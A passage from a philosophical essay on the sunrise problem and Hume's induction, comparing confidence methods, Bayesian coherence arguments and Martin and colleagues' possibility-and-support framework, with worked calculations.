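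The distinction is familiar outside philosophy. An auditor who has found no errors in a company's figures may accept them and sign the accounts without being certain that there are none, so her signature is not evidence of how sure she is. Lee adopts the statistician Richard Royall's list of three distinct conclusions: "I believe G to be true", "I should act as if G were true", and "the observation is evidence supporting G over H". Lee claims at the end of the paper that confidence lets us draw all three, while Costa in effect grants only the second.

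The policy may not give certainty even in Descartes's sense of a warrant to act. Costa allows that confidence methods are well calibrated, meaning that their stated levels match long-run frequencies, and suggests that they suit industrial quality control. But the calibration fails for G. An inspector who becomes completely confident that a batch has no defects after finding ten sound items will be wrong for about 90 percent of the batches in which one item in a hundred is defective. A person who acted as if G were true would also accept Kaplan's bet, which Lee says she shouldn't. The policy is closer to "keep G as the working hypothesis", which is good advice but falls well short of certainty, even in Descartes's sense.

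Lee's text answers part of the criticism. Costa describes confidence as an on-off switch, in contrast to the gradual changes of probability. That is right for G, but after a failure, confidence in other claims comes in degrees. If the sun rose on 99 days out of 100, Lee's method gives a confidence of 0.994 that θ exceeds 0.95. Suppose instead that the sun rises on 2,190,000 days and then fails to rise on the next. Before the failure, Lee's method gives complete confidence in G. Because the implied prior contributes no failure, the confidence density afterward is exactly the posterior that Laplace reached from the same number of sunrises with no failures, and the estimated chance of another sunrise is 0.9999995.

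Lee could also point out that a Bayesian calculation depends on the constant-chance model as much as confidence does, and on a prior too. Costa accepts that choosing a prior requires judgment. But he objects that confidence provides no rule for what to believe in a single case, while Bayes's rule at least specifies how beliefs should change. He bases his own answer to Hume on that.

Martin and colleagues (2026) don't discuss Lee, but they object to any method that reaches certainty about θ from finite experience. Their example is the maximum likelihood estimate, the value of θ that makes the record most probable. After any unbroken run, this estimate is 1. They argue that no finite experience can give certainty, so a method that leads to it "must be flawed". As a reply to Lee this would beg the question, because Lee denies the premise. The error rates are a better argument against complete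 confidence, and they use Neyman's standard, which is how often the method would be wrong.

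## Giving up certainty: coherence and possibility

Costa answers Hume that a rational person needs coherence, which means having credences that fit together and changing them consistently when she learns something. She doesn't need certainty about the next sunrise or a proof that nature is uniform. Bayesians had defended this idea for decades. Ian Hacking sets it out in a textbook chapter, *Learning from Experience as an Evasion of the Problem of Induction*. His imaginary Bayesian grants Hume that a person can form any opinion she likes from a given set of reasons. But the Bayesian replies that adults already have many opinions, and the question that concerns us is whether they modify them reasonably when new evidence arrives.

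This evades Hume's question, as Hacking acknowledges in his title. Howson (2000), in *Hume's Problem*, claims more. He thinks that Hume's argument is correct and that Hume discovered something about logic in making it: a sound inductive inference needs, besides the data, an assumption that gives some possibilities more weight than others. Given such an assumption, an induction can be as sound as a deduction. Anyone who accepts that every loaf on the shelf is rye must accept that any particular loaf there is rye, and nobody expects logic to prove the premise. Likewise, anyone who starts with Haldane's prior, which gives G (the sun rises every day forever) a probability of 1/2, must give G a probability of 11/12 after ten sunrises. Howson holds that nobody can justify the prior in any absolute sense: "you must put synthetic judgements in to get synthetic judgements out."

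Initial probabilities often matter less as data accumulate. In the constant-chance model, 90 sunrises in 100 mornings multiply the odds on θ = 0.9 against θ = 0.5 by about 10¹⁶. That outweighs almost any initial disagreement, provided nobody gave either value a probability of 0. But the green emeralds observed so far fit the green and grue hypotheses equally well, so Howson concludes that evidence alone cannot show whether nature will change, and that "Hume was right".

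### Costa's argument from consistency

Costa wants to show that Bayes's rule is the only consistent way to learn, and takes the argument from E. T. Jaynes. *Probability Theory as Logic* (Jaynes, 1990) argues that probabilities express logical inferences about individual cases and need not correspond to physical tendencies in things. This view suits the sunrise question, which is about a single event.

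1. Represent the plausibility of A, given B, by a number P(A | B).
2. If there are several ways to reach a conclusion, they must all give the same number.
3. When information is complete, the numbers must become 0 or 1, as in ordinary logic.
4. In Jaynes's theory, the usual laws of probability follow from these requirements. One is the product rule, P(A and B | C) = P(A | C) × P(B | A and C).
5. "A and B" is the same claim as "B and A", so P(A | C) × P(B | A and C) = P(B | C) × P(A | B and C).
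6. Dividing by P(B | C) gives Bayes's rule.

Costa concludes that the question of why the future should resemble the past is misplaced. A Bayesian never asserts that it will, but conditions her expectations on the information she has. The same rule that raised her expectation of a sunrise will lower it if the sun fails to rise tomorrow. With Laplace's prior, the probability of a sunrise after ten days is 11/12 if the sun rose every day and 10/12 if it failed to rise once. Costa regards a probability below 1 as a strength, because it describes a state of information and leaves room for correction.

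Costa's treatment of G, the claim that the sun will always rise, is less tidy. Costa says that a rational scientist gives G a plausibility close to 1, but recommends Laplace's formula for tomorrow's sunrise, and Laplace's prior makes the probability of G exactly 0. To bring it close to 1, the scientist needs a point mass on θ = 1, which Costa criticizes as arbitrary. If that point gets half the prior, the posterior probability of G after n sunrises is (n+1)/(n+2), as Costa says in one place. Elsewhere Costa gives (n+1)/(n+3), which can't be right, because at n = 0 it equals 1/3 instead of the prior probability of 1/2.

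### Coherence without learning

Someone who gives every sequence of mornings the same probability satisfies all of Costa's requirements and applies Bayes's rule, yet she never learns from past mornings. So coherence alone does not require anyone to expect the sunrise.

Costa's remedy is to use the principle of maximum entropy, which means choosing the probabilities that assume least beyond what a person knows. Entropy measures how spread out a set of probabilities is. But if the possibilities are the eight sequences of three mornings, the most spread-out choice gives each a probability of 1/8, as the woman who never learns does. Her probabilities have an entropy of 3 bits, while Laplace's have about 2.79. Suppose she also knows that the average number of sunrises in three mornings should be 2.7. Maximum entropy then gives each morning a probability of 0.9, independently of the others, so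 she still learns nothing from the record. If we apply the principle to θ instead, we get the uniform prior and Laplace's rule. Coherence permits both ways of applying the principle, so someone has to choose between them.

Costa also cites work showing that updating by Bayes's rule maximizes expected accuracy, as judged by the person's own probabilities. The woman who never learns expects a squared error of 0.25 from her forecast of 1/2 and 0.49 from our forecast of 0.99, so she thinks hers is more accurate and ours is reckless. Costa adds that coherent beliefs tend toward the truth in the long run "under broad conditions of regularity", but the woman's prior does not meet those conditions.

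Costa acknowledges that different priors can lead to different conclusions, and that treating one's list of hypotheses as complete is an idealization. These seem to be larger concessions than Costa allows. Coherence determines only what follows from a person's starting point, so Hume's question becomes which starting points are reasonable.

### Can the rule be right if the starting point isn't?

Howson would answer that this confuses two questions, what to believe about unobserved cases and how to change beliefs when evidence comes in. He thought a logic of induction has to answer only the second. De Canson (2025) gives the most careful examination of this defense in *Bayesianism and the Inferential Solution to Hume's Problem*, and points out that nobody, including Howson, had worked it out in detail.

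The obvious objection is that Bayes's rule produces justified beliefs only from justified ones. Frank Ramsey, who laid the foundations of the Bayesian theory of belief in 1926, raised it, and Okasha and the philosopher Marc Lange have repeated it. But de Canson thinks Howson can answer it with an idea from Charles Sanders Peirce, who held that inquiry never starts from complete doubt. People start with the beliefs they have, "prejudices" included, and need to justify only changes to them. On this account, a person who sees a new sunrise revises her whole view of the world, so induction is more than an inference from some mornings to another.

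De Canson traces the trouble to what Bayes's rule requires. The rule is conservative, in that a person who follows it discards whatever the new evidence contradicts and keeps the rest of her old opinions in the same proportions. Suppose a man has always been convinced that the sun will rise through today and never again, and this morning he sees it rise. We can understand what the rule requires of him in two ways.

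- He ought not to combine that prior with any expectation except darkness tomorrow. This leaves open that the fault lies in his prior, so it doesn't follow that he ought to expect darkness.
- Since he has that prior, he ought to expect darkness tomorrow.

Howson needs the stronger demand, that a person stay as close as possible to her old opinions, because a rule of inference has to take her from those opinions to a definite conclusion. De Canson argues that telling her to be faithful to her prior already endorses that prior, so nobody can justify the rule while leaving priors unjustified. A follower of Howson must therefore either justify priors or give up Bayes's rule as the logic of induction. Ramsey gave up the rule in this role and judged habits of mind by whether they mostly lead to true opinions.

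A Bayesian can reply that there is a middle position. Having a credence already means endorsing it, in the sense of relying on it, and a person can do that without being able to justify it to anyone else. This seems a fair description of how people live, and it makes sense of the advice to be consistent with oneself. But it applies equally to the man who expects darkness. He is as faithful to his opinions as we are to ours, and neither of us has a reason that the other must accept.

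### False confidence

Howson and Costa both assume that degrees of belief obey the laws of probability, so whatever a person withholds from a claim she must give to its denial. The statistician Ryan Martin and several colleagues think this is a mistake when information is poor. Their main argument comes from the satellite problem, in which poor data make a collision look unlikely. Balch, Martin and Ferson (2017) show in *Satellite Conjunction Analysis and the False Confidence Theorem* that if the uncertainty about the distance between two satellites is ten times their combined size, the calculated probability of a collision can never exceed about 0.5 percent. The operator will be at least 99.5 percent confident of safety even if the satellites are heading straight at each other.

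Treating small probabilities as alarming doesn't fix this. A NASA team treats a calculated collision probability above 0.00044 as high risk. For two objects with a combined radius of five meters, the calculated probability can't get that high until the uncertainty falls below about 170 meters. Until then, the team can't recognize a real collision course as high risk. Balch and colleagues trace the error to the rule that probabilities add up to 1, which turns the lack of reason to believe in a collision, when the data are poor, into a strong belief that there won't be one.

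Their false confidence theorem generalizes the point to any method that turns data into an ordinary smooth probability distribution over an unknown quantity. Whatever the true value is, there is a false claim about it to which the method will almost always give a high probability. The proof is short, and Laplace's method after ten mornings illustrates it.

1. Suppose that the true θ is 0.7.
2. Whatever happens on the ten mornings, Laplace's posterior density is never higher than 11.
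3. The interval from 0.6996 to 0.7004 has a width of 0.0008, so its posterior probability is at most 11 × 0.0008, or 0.0088.
4. So the claim that θ lies outside that interval always gets a probability above 0.99, and it is false.

One can object that only someone who already knew θ would think of this claim. Balch and colleagues accept that each case must be checked to see whether the affected claims matter in practice. A collision matters, and so does G. If the sun will rise every day forever, Laplace's method assigns probability 1 to the false claim that it will someday fail to rise, however long the record.

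The theorem doesn't cover Haldane's point mass, which has the opposite problem. If θ is 0.99, ten sunrises in a row happen about 90 percent of the time, and Haldane's method then gives the false G a probability of 0.92. A Bayesian can answer that the method is right on average if G is true in half of the cases and θ is evenly spread in the rest. That answer is good for someone who trusts the prior, but Martin and his colleagues want a guarantee that holds for every θ separately.

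They call a method valid if, whatever the true value of θ, it gives a false claim support of 0.95 or more at most 5 percent of the time, support of 0.9 or more at most 10 percent of the time, and so on for every level.

### From relative likelihood to support

Martin and colleagues give each claim two numbers instead of one. Possibility measures how far the data leave a claim open, and support measures how much evidence they provide for it. Before any data, every claim that isn't settled by logic has a possibility of 1 and a support of 0. These values express complete ignorance, which no single prior can do. Martin and colleagues construct the numbers for ten sunrises in ten days in four steps, without a prior.

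1. **Relative likelihood.** For each θ, divide the probability of a record by its probability under the θ that fits that record best. An unbroken record fits θ = 1 best, and θ = 1 gives it probability 1, so the relative likelihood of θ is θ¹⁰. For θ = 0.9 it is 0.349.
2. **Possibility of a value.** Suppose that θ is the true value, and ask how probable it is that ten days would produce a record that fits θ no better than the actual one does, judged by relative likelihood. This is a p-value.
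3. **Possibility of a hypothesis.** Take the largest possibility among the values of θ that the hypothesis allows.
4. **Support for a hypothesis.** Subtract the possibility of its negation from 1.

The table shows the second step for θ = 0.9.

| Sunrises in ten days | Probability if θ = 0.9 | Relative likelihood of θ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.349 | 0.349 |
| 9 | 0.387 | 1 |
| 8 | 0.194 | 0.641 |
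| 7 | 0.057 | 0.215 |
| 6 or fewer | 0.013 | below 0.05 |

Records of eight or nine sunrises fit θ = 0.9 better than the actual record does. The remaining records, including the actual one, have a total probability of about 0.42 if θ = 0.9, and this total is the possibility of θ = 0.9. Smaller values of θ have lower possibilities, so the hypothesis that θ lies between 0.7 and 0.9 also has a possibility of 0.42. The values with possibilities above 0.05 form a 95 percent confidence set from 0.733 to 1.

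The hypothesis that θ is above 0.9 gets a support of 0.58 (1 − 0.42). If θ were exactly 0.9, the hypothesis would be false and would get that much support only after an unbroken run, which would happen 35 percent of the time. Validity allows this up to 42 percent of the time. Laplace's posterior probability for the same hypothesis is 0.69. Validity would allow a false hypothesis that much support at most 31 percent of the time, so his method slightly breaks the guarantee.

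### "Always" stays possible and gets no support

G corresponds to θ = 1, which has a possibility of 1 because no other value fits an unbroken record better. But values just below 1 also have a possibility of 1, so the negation of G does too, and the support for G is 0. Martin and colleagues remark in passing that the possibility is 1 from θ = (n−1)/n upward, which for ten days would be 0.9. This conflicts with the possibility of 0.42 that they give for θ = 0.9. Recalculating gives a threshold of about 0.963, above which an unbroken run fits θ at least as well as any other record would.

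More sunrises don't change this. After n days, the possibility is 1 for any daily chance of failure up to roughly 1/(2.718 × n). After Laplace's 1,826,213 sunrises, that range includes an average of one failure in five million days. A longer record does increase the support for claims slightly weaker than G. The table applies the same four steps to longer unbroken records.

| Support for the claim that | After 10 sunrises | After 100 | After 1,000 |
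|---|---|---|---|
| θ is above 0.9 | 0.58 | over 0.999 | over 0.999 |
| θ is above 0.99 | 0 | 0.55 | over 0.999 |
| θ is above 0.999 | 0 | 0 | 0.55 |
| θ is exactly 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Martin and colleagues explain the two numbers with bets. The support for a claim is the most you would pay for a ticket that pays a dollar if the claim is true, and its possibility is the least you would accept for selling one. For G, you would pay nothing and sell for no less than a dollar. These prices fit the sunrise record, because a million sunrises give no evidence against G but also can't distinguish it from the claim that the sun very rarely fails to rise. A single probability has to combine these two facts, and Lee's confidence of 1 doesn't reflect the second.

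### A number for tomorrow

Someone deciding whether to sow wheat needs a single probability for tomorrow's sunrise, which a pair of numbers about θ doesn't provide. Martin and colleagues consider all the probability distributions over θ that give no hypothesis more probability than its possibility. After ten sunrises, the average value of θ under these distributions ranges from about 0.89 to 1. They choose the estimate that minimizes the largest expected squared error under any of these distributions.

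After two sunrises the result is 0.75, the same as Laplace's. With more sunrises it lies between Laplace's value and the higher one from Jeffreys's Beta(1/2,1/2) prior. After ten it is about 0.94, compared with 0.917 for Laplace and 0.955 for Jeffreys. The result is always below 1, because values of θ below 1 always remain possible.

Martin and colleagues consider this better than the Bayesian estimates because nobody has to invent a prior. That is an advantage, but the procedure still requires choosing how to measure error, and a different measure would give a different number. The validity guarantee covers claims about θ and doesn't single out this estimate for tomorrow.

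### The reply to Popper and Miller

Popper and Miller argued that evidence E always lowers the probability of "H or not E", the part of a hypothesis H that they thought went beyond the evidence. For example, H could be the claim that θ is above 0.9, and E could be ten sunrises in ten days. With Laplace's prior, the probability of "H or not E" falls from 0.97 to 0.69 when E happens. Martin and colleagues show that support for "H or not E" can rise instead. Once E has happened, "H or not E" is true only if θ is above 0.9, so its support equals the support for H, which has risen from 0 to 0.58.

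This result is correct but less significant than it looks. Once E has happened, "H or not E" is equivalent to H, so the rise is just the rise in support for H, and it starts from 0 because the method starts every claim there. Most critics also think that Popper and Miller picked out the wrong part of the hypothesis, in which case their argument needed no answer. Support for G, meanwhile, stays at 0.

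### What the method has to assume

Martin and colleagues assume that a person begins with no knowledge about θ, which they call "quite unrealistic". An astronomer knows that the sun will run out of fuel, but the method gives G a possibility of 1 after every unbroken record because it cannot use that knowledge. Martin has begun to develop versions that can start from partial knowledge.

They also take the constant-chance model as given and treat comparing it with reality as a separate step, which they don't discuss. That step is the one that matters for Hume's question. No constant θ describes a sun that rises every day until today and never again. If we add this hypothesis to the list, its possibility is 1, because it gives the actual record a probability of 1. The support for "θ is above 0.9" then drops from 0.58 to 0, since its negation now includes a hypothesis that fits perfectly.

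The estimate for tomorrow also falls to exactly 1/2. The list now contains one hypothesis on which a sunrise is certain and another on which it is impossible, both with a possibility of 1, so 1/2 is the estimate with the smallest worst error. It stays at 1/2 however long the record is, just as it does for the woman who gives every sequence the same probability. A Bayesian can keep a hypothesis like the second on the list by giving it a tiny prior, but a method without priors has to leave it off.
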